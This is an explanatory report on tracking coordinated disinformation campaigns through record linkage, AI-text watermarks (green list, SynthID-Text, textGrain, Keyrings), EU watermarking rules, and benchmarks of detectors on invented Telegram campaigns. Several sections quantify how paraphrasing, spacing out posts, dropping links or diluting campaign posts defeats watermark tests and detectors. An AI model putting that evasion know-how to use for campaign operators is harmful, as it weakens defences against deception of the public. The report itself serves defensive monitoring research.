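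The size of the operation also affects the prior odds. If an operator wrote 1% of the posts in a collection, as in the example, two posts picked at random both come from that operator about once in 10,000 pairs. If the operator wrote only 200 posts out of a million, this happens once in 25 million pairs, and the three clues that gave a 99% probability of a common source give only 3%.

Starting from a known campaign post largely solves this problem. The prior odds that one other post comes from the same operator are about 1 in 5,000, and the same three clues raise the probability to more than 99%. For small campaigns, linkage is therefore much better at extending a known case than at discovering a new one.

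### Operators who adapt

Unlike people in old census records, operators can change their habits to avoid being linked. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls post timing "trivially easy to change". The study instead looked for regular statistical patterns in how fast and how often pages shared links, using 11.2 million posts from 16,169 popular pages. Those patterns are harder to disguise, though an operator who knew about them could still try.

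In the example, an operator who spaces posts more than six hours apart and stops linking to the same site reduces the probability from 99% to 0.9%. The missing clues count as evidence that the posts are unrelated because the model's values of m describe the operator's old habits. If the monitor gave missing clues a weight of zero, the probability would be 4%, which is too low to link the posts but might be enough to justify a review.

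A monitor can update m whenever someone exposes a new campaign and rely more on clues that are hard to change, such as the age of accounts. FlexRL estimates how likely an item such as a postcode is to have changed as time passes. In a simulated test, this raised recall from 44% to 57%, while the share of false links stayed at 18%. A monitor could similarly give less weight to a change of domain when two posts are months apart. However, FlexRL estimates the rate of change from past links, so it wouldn't predict that an operator will change everything at once after reading a report about the campaign.

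### How many links are false

Checking a sample by hand is the most direct way to find false links. In *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets*, Horng, Yin and colleagues (2023) used fastLink to connect 36,245 records from the Gun Violence Archive, which gives exact locations, with 30,592 from a US government system that describes the victims. They blocked the records by state and compared city, postcode, date and number of people killed. With a threshold of 0.85, fastLink returned 27,420 links in about two minutes.

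The researchers then spent several days checking 942 of these links against written descriptions of the shootings. They judged 849 correct and 72 false, and couldn't decide on 21, so about 90% were correct. They called this figure sensitivity (recall), but it is precision, because they checked only pairs that fastLink had linked. It doesn't measure how many links fastLink missed. They also took the sample from public lists of particular kinds of cases, such as mass shootings and killings of children, rather than at random, so precision may be different for ordinary shootings.

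When nobody can check the links by hand, the program can estimate the share of false links from its own probabilities. If three links have probabilities of 99%, 90% and 81%, the average is 90%, so about 10% of such links should be false. This estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities. If overlapping clues have inflated them, the estimated share of false links will be too low.

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, proposed a check that doesn't rely on those probabilities. They generate artificial records with the same mix of birth years, regions and other items as the real ones and add them to the larger file, increasing its size by 10%. Any link to an artificial record must be false, so the number of such links shows how often the program goes wrong:

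estimated share of false links = (links to artificial records × real records / artificial records) / links between real records

Suppose a monitor adds 1,000 artificial posts to 10,000 real ones. The program makes 400 links between real posts and 8 links to artificial ones. Since there are ten times as many real posts as artificial ones, an estimated 80 of the 400 links are false, or 20%.

The researchers tested this on surveys in which they knew the true links. The table's first row covers a full Italian household survey, and the second covers an American survey of older people.

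| Survey linked with fastLink | True share of false links | Estimate from fastLink's probabilities | Estimate from artificial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian survey | 70% | 13% | 64% |
| American survey | 49% | 35% | 63% |

The artificial records gave a far better estimate for Italy. For the American survey, the two estimates were about equally wrong, one too high and the other too low. An overestimate is at least the safer mistake when considering whether to accuse an account of belonging to a campaign.

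The 2026 test of FlexRL on one Italian region shows how hard linkage can be with weak clues. The two waves had 898 people in common. At the chosen threshold, FlexRL made 282 links, of which 16% were false, and found only 26% of the true links. The estimated share of false links was 2% based on FlexRL's own probabilities and 10% based on the artificial records. Robach and colleagues had expected the probability-based estimate to be biased because sex and occupation were associated, which violates the independence assumption. Merging two of the original items had not removed all the overlap.

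FlexRL was still more precise than fastLink. At default settings, 26% of FlexRL's links in this region were false, compared with 65% of fastLink's, but FlexRL found 33% of the true links while fastLink found 52%. These files held about 1,500 people each, and the clues included birth year and region of birth, which people can't easily change. Linking posts by an operator who is trying to hide will probably be harder.

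The artificial-record check could work for posts, but the artificial posts would need the same overlaps between clues as real ones. If a program gave them random times and links, these would rarely match those of real posts about breaking news, and the estimate of false matches would be too low. It might be better to add real posts about the same events from accounts clearly unrelated to the campaign.

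### Linkage with language models

fastLink and Splink normally compare text by its spelling, which makes them nearly useless for paraphrases. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, presents an alternative called EnsembleLink that needs no training on labelled pairs. For each record, it retrieves up to 30 candidates by embedding similarity and up to 30 by shared character sequences. Four scoring methods, including a reranker, then rank the candidates. A method that often disagrees with the others gets less weight.

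One test matched summaries of US bills to the bills themselves. EnsembleLink's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.8 out of 100, while fastLink and Splink each scored 0.1 at their default settings. On voter records, where names and birth years usually agree, the three were almost equal, at 97.5 for EnsembleLink, 96.7 for fastLink and 97.4 for Splink.

The comparison on bills is a little unfair to the older model, because its poor result comes from the way the two programs compare text. A monitor could use the same formula with embedding similarity as a clue.

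EnsembleLink also made many false links when a record had no match. In one test that joined two tables of products, it linked 73% of the records that had no counterpart in the other table. On names in six foreign languages, the figure was 34%. This would be a serious problem on a social network, where almost no post belongs to the campaign. A stricter cutoff would reduce false links but miss more true ones.

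Matching a bill to its summary is closer to claim matching than to finding a common source. A language model's score would be most useful as the similarity clue in the Fellegi-Sunter model, alongside timing, links, images and account age.

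## Watermarks and what rewording does to them

A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that the model's developer puts in the text on purpose, unlike the clues used in record linkage, which operators leave by accident. Only someone with the developer's secret key can test for it. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it remains when someone copies a post from X to Telegram. Rewording weakens it, so a monitor needs to know how much of the pattern is left and how much text is needed to detect it.

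### How a key influences word choice

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is one of the simplest keyed watermarks. It adds three steps:

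1. The program combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, here a quarter, on a green list.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every green token by the same factor before it picks the next one.

The list changes with the previous token, so "says" may be green after "council" but not after "mayor". If the green tokens together have a 25% chance of selection, a factor of 2.5 raises it to about 45%. If the model is 99% sure of a token that isn't green, the same factor raises the chance of a green one from at most 1% to at most about 2.5%. The mark therefore builds up where the model has a free choice of words, and names and figures carry little of it.

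Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If g is the green share of the vocabulary, T tokens of unmarked text should contain about gT green ones. The test compares this with the actual count G:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. With g = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If a passage of that length contains 90, z is 40/6.1, or about 6.5.

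Unmarked text would almost never score that high. Under the normal approximation, it scores 2 or higher about once in 44 tests and 4 or higher about once in 32,000. A monitor who tests a million posts therefore needs a threshold of at least 4. For short posts, the approximation understates how often unmarked text scores high, so an exact binomial calculation is better.

### What is left after rewording

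Suppose someone paraphrases the 200-token passage and 30% of the excess survives. The passage then has 62 green tokens, and z falls to 2.0. Because z grows with the square root of the length, the monitor would need 200 × (4/1.96)², or about 830 tokens of equally reworded text, to reach a z of 4.

Short posts are hard to detect even without rewording. An unedited post of 60 tokens, or about 45 words, would have 27 green tokens, compared with the 15 expected by chance. Its z-score would be only 3.6, and the same paraphrase would lower it to 1.1.

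The 30% figure is invented but seems realistic. In 2023 tests on 200-token passages with a green-list watermark, GPT-3.5 paraphrases still scored higher than unwatermarked text in at least 85% of comparisons. If the scores are roughly normal, that implies an average z-score of at least 1.5.

How much of a watermark survives rewording depends partly on how many preceding tokens the program combines with the key. When someone replaces a token, the test loses the signal from that token and from any later token whose score depended on it. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain both use the four preceding tokens. If someone replaces 10% of tokens at random, about 59% of the tokens (0.9⁵) are unchanged and still follow four unchanged tokens. With only one preceding token, the share is 81%. If someone replaces 25%, the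 share is about 24% with four preceding tokens and 56% with one.

### The marks that companies use

A green list makes some words more likely than the model would. The newer marks change only the source of randomness and leave each word's probability the same on average across keys. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows the digits can check whether the players used them.

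Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so the same token can come up more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to score each candidate, and compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the higher-scoring one from each pair until one is left.

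In the smallest possible tournament, two candidate tokens each score 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the tokens differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time for unmarked text. If they are the same, the tournament adds no mark. The detector recalculates the scores for the whole text and checks whether their average is too high for unmarked text.

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic likewise reports no effect on Claude's writing in its own tests. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that nobody outside the two companies can currently check such claims.

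OpenAI introduced textGrain in October 2026. Li Xiang, first author on its technical report, gives a simple example in an interview with a Chinese newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%.

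With some other watermarks, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a model can give the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt. textGrain leaves the choice partly to chance. It measures how open the choice is as entropy, which is zero when only one word is possible and high when many are about equally likely. A budget limits how much of this entropy the key can use.

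The textGrain detector turns each token into a number Y between 0 and 1 and adds up

S = −Σ log(1 − Y)

In unwatermarked text, each term averages 1, so the sum over 200 tokens should be about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A much larger sum suggests a watermark.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, treat rewording as the example above does, as a share of tokens that keep their connection to the key. They prove that no test can find textGrain's mark if that share shrinks too fast as texts get longer, or if the words are too predictable. But if a fixed share survives and the text allows some freedom of word choice, a test can find the mark given enough text. In the standard setting, OpenAI's simple sum is enough.

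Mistral, a French developer, published its Keyrings method in December 2026. It builds on Gumbel-max sampling, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a random number u between 0 and 1. The program picks the candidate with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it. This selects each token with exactly that probability. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the larger number wins, so the winner's number averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text.

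Gumbel-max sampling produces the same text when someone repeats a prompt. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral addresses this by keeping several sets of keys and picking one at random for each request. TextSeal, another Gumbel-max watermark, switches between two keys during generation.

It is hard to tell which of these marks is best. OpenAI reports that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tested. Mistral reports that Keyrings beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and the successor to TextSeal. *TextSeal2* (2026), the paper on that successor, reports that textGrain had the highest detection at a given level of output variety among the methods it compares, but rejects it partly because it slows the model down. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, so they may have tuned rival methods badly, as happened with MinHash.

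### Measured detection rates

OpenAI tested textGrain with a target false positive rate of 1% and detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower because a proof leaves less choice of words. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company gave no percentages for mathematics in its text.

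The table shows what happened to 400-token passages when OpenAI replaced some words with synonyms. The last two columns give the record linkage ratios for whether the passage began as marked text, assuming the false positive rate really is 1%.

| Words replaced | Share of passages detected | A positive result multiplies the odds by | A negative result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92 | 0.08 |
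| 10% | 66% | 66 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

A positive result is still informative after a quarter of the words have changed, but a negative one provides almost no information. A full paraphrase usually changes far more than that. The 400-token passages are also about 300 words long, several times the length of a typical post.

Mistral reports that it detects 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false positive target of 0.1%. The texts were unedited outputs of 256 tokens, so the result doesn't show how well detection works after rewording. It also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's result, because the companies used different texts and lengths.

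The stricter target makes a big difference to a monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts carry a mark. A detector that finds 80% of them with a false positive rate of 1% produces 80 correct flags and 99 false ones. A detector that finds 93% with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 93 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

### When the false positive rate is wrong

These figures all depend on the detector meeting its target on unmarked text. Dao and colleagues checked this for seven text watermarks by running 1,000 keys on collections of unmarked text, usually of 10,000 passages each.

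A target of flagging 1% of human text may hold only on average over all possible keys, while a company uses a particular key. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average would be 1%, but a company with one of the worse keys would flag 10%. The researchers called a key bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. On the worst collection for each method, 14.7% of green-list keys and 4.5% of textGrain keys were bad.

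Bad keys arise because people reuse phrases. If a key happens to put many common word pairs on its green lists, ordinary text will contain too many green tokens. A sequence of five tokens recurs less often than a pair, so marks that use four preceding tokens have fewer bad keys. These marks also lose more of their signal when someone edits the text.

SynthID-Text's main detector has no theoretical formula for unmarked text, so users have to set its threshold by running it on samples. Dao and colleagues used web pages for this, and the detector met its target on other web pages from the same collection. On Python code, it wrongly flagged over a third of the passages on average. Almost no keys were bad on about half of the 12 text collections they tested, and almost all keys were bad on the rest. The detector also got worse as more years separated the samples from the tested text.

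The companies' systems may do better than this, because Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's report and only suspect that Google uses the version of SynthID-Text they tested. But social media posts also differ from web pages, so a monitor can't assume that the advertised rate applies to posts.

A monitor with access to a detector can test it on posts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. These posts can't carry any of the watermarks described here, so any flag is a false positive. They should come from the same platform as the suspect posts and be in the same language. Newer posts would make a better comparison, but only if the monitor can be sure that no model helped write them.

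For marks with a theoretical formula, a much stricter threshold also helps. Dao and colleagues show that requiring a result with a probability of 0.0025% in unmarked text keeps the risk below 1%, even after allowing for bad keys. With this threshold, detection on 1,000-token passages stayed at 99.9% for textGrain and fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green list. Detection drops more on short passages.

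### Testing linked posts together

If single posts are too short, a monitor can test many of them as one text. Take 30 posts of 60 tokens each, all reworded so heavily that only 30% of the excess survives. Each has an average z of 1.1, which is useless by itself. Together they have 1,800 tokens, of which 558 are green where chance predicts 450. The excess of 108 is 5.9 standard deviations:

z = 108 / √(1,800 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 108 / 18.4 = 5.9

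The same reasoning applies to textGrain. If its scores are roughly normal, a detection rate of 17% at a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to an average z of about 1.4. Ten such passages would have a combined z of about 4.3.

The monitor has to choose the posts by something other than their watermark scores, such as shared links and timing, and fix the list before looking at any scores. Suppose a monitor instead tests 60 unmarked posts and pools the 30 that score highest. The top half of random z-scores averages about 0.8, so the pool's z-score will be around 0.8 × √30, or 4.4, even without any watermark. Testing many different pools also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 pools, the chance of at least one is up to 20 times higher.

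Wrong links weaken the result. If 10 of the 30 posts came from someone who doesn't use the model, z would fall from 5.9 to 3.9. The same happens if an operator wrote some of the posts with another company's model, because each company has its own key.

Repeated wording causes the opposite error. An unmarked post of 60 tokens has about a one in seven chance of containing 19 or more green tokens by luck. A post with exactly 19 has a z-score of 1.2, but if the monitor pools 30 copies and counts every token, the z-score rises to 6.5, even though the copies add no new evidence. The test should count each distinct combination of a token and its context only once, as Dao and colleagues did for the green list. Removing near-duplicates first would also help.

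Pooling also magnifies the error from a bad key. Suppose common phrases make ordinary text 27% green when the formula assumes 25%. This raises z by less than 0.4 for a single post, but by 2.0 for a pool of 1,800 tokens and 6.2 for a pool of 18,000, enough to make a large set of human posts look watermarked. Comparing the result with pools of the same size from unconnected accounts writing about the same subject would reveal the error.

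Outsiders may find pooling difficult. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, so there are no scores to add up. A monitor could submit the posts as one text, but with a method that uses four preceding tokens, the first four tokens of each post (about 7% of a 60-token post) would lose their context. Keyrings makes pooling harder still, since posts from separate requests may have different sets of keys.

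A pool can also score high when only some of its posts carry the mark. Fifteen unedited posts from the model and fifteen written by people would together score 9.8.

### Marks in the meaning of sentences

Some researchers have tried to make the mark survive paraphrase by putting it in whole sentences. SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the space of sentence embeddings into regions. The key and the previous sentence determine which regions are valid. The model writes a sentence, and if its embedding falls outside the valid regions, the program discards it and has the model write another. A good paraphrase has nearly the same embedding as the original, so it usually stays in the same region even if every word is different.

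Hou and colleagues reworded watermarked text with three paraphrasing programs, including GPT-3.5, and their sentence-level watermark survived better than a green-list watermark. SAMark, AliMark and SemField are other sentence-level watermarks designed to survive paraphrasing.

The green-list formula also works for sentences. Suppose a quarter of the regions are valid. In an unedited article of 12 marked sentences, all 12 fall in valid regions, compared with 3 expected by chance, so z is 6.0. If paraphrasing moves four of the sentences to random regions, about 9 will still be in valid ones, and z falls to 4.0, which is still high enough to detect the watermark.

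Short posts don't benefit as much. Even if both sentences of a two-sentence post are in valid regions, that happens in unmarked text one time in 16, so the monitor would still have to pool posts. Thirty two-sentence watermarked posts with the same losses would have 45 of 60 sentences in valid regions, which gives a z of 8.9.

These marks also take more computation, because with a quarter of the regions valid, the model has to generate about four versions of each sentence on average. Merging or splitting sentences can break the sequence that the test relies on. Since embeddings often place a claim close to its denial, the mark could survive when someone reverses the meaning of a sentence.

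The watermarks that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral describe all work on tokens. Li told 樊's newspaper that the two directions for future research are watermarks based on meaning and detectors that combine several signals, and that both face serious technical difficulties.

Repeated paraphrasing weakens watermarks further. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased text with a green-list watermark up to five times, and the detection rate kept falling. If each round left 30% of the excess, two rounds would leave 9%. A 200-token passage would then have a z of 0.6, and reaching 4 would take about 9,300 tokens, or 154 posts of 60 tokens. A second round may do less damage than the first, though, because some words are hard to replace and will survive both.

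### What EU law requires

Watermarks have spread quickly because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. The article requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how providers can comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. ACS, the Australian computing society, reports that the rules make an exception for "very short text". The Code sets the minimum length at 200 tokens.

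Most social media posts are well below that minimum, so a provider can follow the Code without making the posts detectable. Operators often ask for posts in batches. In the Fish Food case, a single prompt produced seven posts for X. A batch may be long enough to carry a detectable watermark, but each published post is only part of it. A monitor who finds several posts from the same batch can pool them.

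The companies have applied the law differently. Access to the detectors varies too.

| Company | Text that carries the mark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide | On application: regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Businesses can check their own output if the Act requires it. |
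| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, and API text if the customer turns the mark on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Google | Output of Gemini's consumer products | In 2025, journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list |

Anthropic has the broadest coverage. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models as old as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and the mark also applies when businesses use supported models through the main cloud services. The mark may go further than the EU AI Act requires. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that it also applies to text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic responds that the mark can attach only to words Claude chose, and that a handful of corrections may be too few to detect.

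OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". The company says it is keeping the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. Li adds that unlimited access would let people check whether their edits had removed the watermark.

Aaronson told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools. Restricted access makes sense if an open detector would help operators more than monitors. But it also means readers have to trust whichever organisation ran the test, and the companies decide who can run one. Researchers could at least publish the texts they submitted and the results, so that others with access could repeat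 the test.

### What a result proves

A positive result means a particular company's model was probably involved in writing the text at some point. It can't show how much of the text the model wrote. If an activist writes a post in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version will carry the mark, because Claude chose every word. The translation belongs in a count of model output, but the message came from a person and may have nothing to do with a campaign.

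The watermark also can't identify the user, so two posts with Claude's watermark may come from different sources. A watermark doesn't show that a claim is false either, since a council could use a model that watermarks its text to announce the library's correct opening hours.

A negative result is much harder to interpret. A person may have written the text, or it may have been too short or too heavily reworded for the test. It may also have come from an older model, another company's model, or one that doesn't watermark its output. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a supported model, may not mark its output reliably if a developer changes the settings that control its randomness.

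OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT text outside the EU by default, so an operator in Russia or Iran would probably receive unmarked text unless OpenAI took the account to be in the EU. This default excludes many of the operators in OpenAI's own threat reports.

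## Comparing the detectors on campaigns with known members

Much campaign text has no watermark, so a monitor usually has to find it by its wording, meaning, links and timing. To test these methods, researchers need campaigns whose members they know for certain.

### Why known campaigns are scarce

Most known members come from platform takedowns. Between October 2018 and early 2022, X, then called Twitter, published 37 datasets of campaigns it had removed, containing more than 200 million posts. It then began sharing new datasets only with approved researchers. Meta also lets qualified researchers study networks it has disrupted, while Telegram publishes no takedown data.

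Takedowns contain only accounts that a platform has already caught. A detector could find every one of them and still miss operators who hide better. X's public archive also ends before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor test of how well detectors handle text that a language model has reworded.

The labels on the ordinary accounts in such a test are uncertain too. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) built comparison groups for 26 of these campaigns by collecting accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. They warn that some of these accounts may belong to other campaigns, such as one promoting a cryptocurrency. If a detector flagged those accounts, the test would wrongly count them as false positives.

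A detector that does well on one campaign may not do well on the next. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained detectors on archived takedowns. The detectors reached an average F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 out of 1 on accounts from the same state they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on accounts from another state, even though nobody in the archive was trying to evade them.

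Ranking real channels can't show whether a detector is right unless the campaign's members are known. In May 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis ranked six Telegram channels by signs of coordination such as repeated phrasing and bursts of posts. Rybar came last in all six periods they studied, partly because it writes in Russian and shared almost no phrasing with the English-language channels. OpenAI had linked Rybar to the covert Fish Food comments three months earlier, but the ranking alone gave no way to check whether last place was a mistake.

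### Inserting invented campaigns into real data

In TeleTwin, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to a stored copy of real Telegram data, so they knew each campaign's members for certain without posting anything on Telegram. The real data were 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, published in English and Russian between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

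Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote each channel's posts in the voice of a real channel. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day about real headlines as cover, and usually four more pushing the campaign's message. Some messages contained distinctive names, such as that of an invented relief group accused of diverting aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, for example that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

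The researchers tested 20 campaign designs. The channels in a campaign copied the message, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or each restated it in its own voice. The channels posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. The campaigns were set either in a calm fortnight or during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The researchers generated each design three times with different cover channels and averaged the results.

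They then ran five detectors. Three looked for identical texts, shared links and simultaneous posting. The fourth measured word overlap, giving more weight to rare words, and the fifth compared embeddings from a model that handles both languages. For matching posts, the strength of the tie between channels A and B is

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by A × posts by B)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, large news channels ranked above the campaigns, because outlets that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

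The formula also shows that a campaign can hide by publishing fewer campaign posts among its cover posts. A channel with four campaign posts a day publishes 28 of them a week, along with 70 cover posts. If each campaign post matches its counterpart in every other campaign channel and nothing else matches, each tie is 28/98, or 0.29, and the score is 1.43. With one campaign post a day and still 70 cover posts a week, each tie is 7/77, or 0.09, and the score is 0.45. Among the real channels, the median score for similarity of meaning in one calm week was 0.14, and the top tenth scored about 0.44 or more. The slower campaign would therefore be hard to distinguish from the organic channels that most resemble each other.

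### AUC and average precision

The researchers used the ROC-AUC, or AUC, to summarise how well each detector ranked the channels. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

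A detector can have a high AUC and still produce a useless shortlist. Suppose 19 organic channels score higher than all ten campaign channels, and the other 176 score lower. The AUC is 176/195, or 0.90, yet the top ten contains no campaign channels. Average precision, introduced in the section on claim matching, better reflects this failure. It is only 0.21, the mean of 1/20, 2/21 and so on up to 10/29.

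### Which detectors found the campaigns

The table shows the AUC for ten of the designs. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the campaign had ten channels, a distinctively named message, no link and four campaign posts per channel per day in the calm fortnight.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
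| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
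| Paraphrased, over six hours, vague rumour | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voice, over six hours, vague rumour, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors works only while the operator makes the mistake it detects. An operator with a language model can avoid all three mistakes with almost no effort by rewording the posts, spreading them out and dropping the link.

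Word overlap detected fully paraphrased campaigns better than one might expect. Its AUC was 0.86 to 0.93 for ten-channel campaigns with distinctive names in the calm fortnight. The names probably explain much of this, because paraphrases tend to keep them and the detector gives rare words more weight. Counting single words and word pairs rather than longer sequences also helps. The AUC fell to 0.63 with five channels. Each member of such a campaign has only four fellow members, so at least one of its five strongest ties must be with an outsider.

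Similarity of meaning had an AUC of 1.00 and an average precision of at least 0.95 for every campaign with four posts a day, including those that mixed English and Russian.

At one campaign post a day, the AUC still looked good, but average precision was only 0.32 for the paraphrased campaign and 0.18 for the one written in each channel's own voice. An analyst who checked the ten top-ranked channels would typically find one true member of the paraphrased campaign and none of the own-voice campaign. Embeddings had no higher AUC than word overlap on the own-voice campaign.

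### Who gets wrongly flagged

To compare false alarms, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels. With four campaign posts a day, the detector based on similarity of meaning then flagged at most 0.3% of organic channels. The hardest campaign to find had one post a day, written in each channel's own voice, and there the same detector flagged 16.6% of organic channels. It would flag about 32 organic channels along with 8 true members, so about one flag in five would be correct.

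These errors were more common in some political communities than in others. The detector flagged 30% of the channels labelled alternative-geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat each other's official line were at greatest risk of being wrongly flagged.

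Some of these groups are very small. There were only eight Israeli channels, and a detector that flags 30% of such channels in the long run would still flag none of the eight about 6% of the time by chance. Word overlap also produced a different pattern, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones during the war. The unfairness depends on the detector and the period, so a monitor can't assume that the same community will always be at risk.

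### When a language model writes the background

In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real background with a simulation. Qwen simulated 100 of the real channels, generating posts and selecting what to forward based on recent posts, while the program replayed the real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels. The researchers then added campaign channels and ran the same detectors on one simulated week.

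Every detector failed on the simulated network. Similarity of meaning, which had identified the paraphrased campaign perfectly in real data, had an AUC of about 0.6. When it caught 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 organic ones. It couldn't pick out the campaign because the simulated organic channels were also very similar to each other in meaning. Their median similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for real organic channels.

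This comparison changes more than the background, because the campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. By the earlier calculation, the extra posts would lower a member's score to about 0.40 even against the real background, close to a member's score in the campaigns with one post a day. The detector still had an AUC of about 0.9 on those campaigns in real data. The extra cover posts may therefore have lowered the AUC, but its fall to 0.6 probably comes mainly from the uniform background.

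Real platforms could move in this direction as more people write with language models, but the figure of 40 is not a forecast. One model generated the posts for all the simulated channels, which covered the conflict roughly twice as often as the real ones did. People use several models and often edit the output, which should preserve more variety.

To test what happens when a message spreads beyond the campaign, the researchers also put the campaign's posts into the feeds of organic channels in some runs of the simulation. Between 10 and 15 of those channels then restated the message in their own posts, while none did so in the runs without this exposure. The detector mistook many of these channels for campaign members.

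The evidence that the detector wrongly flagged organic channels because they had adopted the campaign's message is fairly weak. In the runs with a paraphrased campaign, it flagged 11 of the 15 organic channels that had adopted the message (73%), but it also flagged about 54% of all organic channels. The explanation is still plausible, and counting these channels as members would exaggerate the size of the campaign.

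### How far the results apply to real platforms

The first experiment is good evidence that embeddings can recover a reworded campaign if its message makes up a large enough share of its posts. This share matters more than the number of campaign posts. The contractor Two Six Technologies reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. TeleTwin's scores would hardly change if these accounts cut campaign and cover posts by the same proportion, but the accounts would become harder to find if they mainly cut campaign posts.

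The perfect scores may partly reflect how the researchers built the campaigns. The same model wrote all the cover posts from the same day's headlines, so these posts may resemble each other more than those of real channels do. Cover posts alone can't explain the 1.00, because the campaigns with one post a day had the same cover and scored lower. But the cover posts could have contributed to the 0.87 and 0.94.

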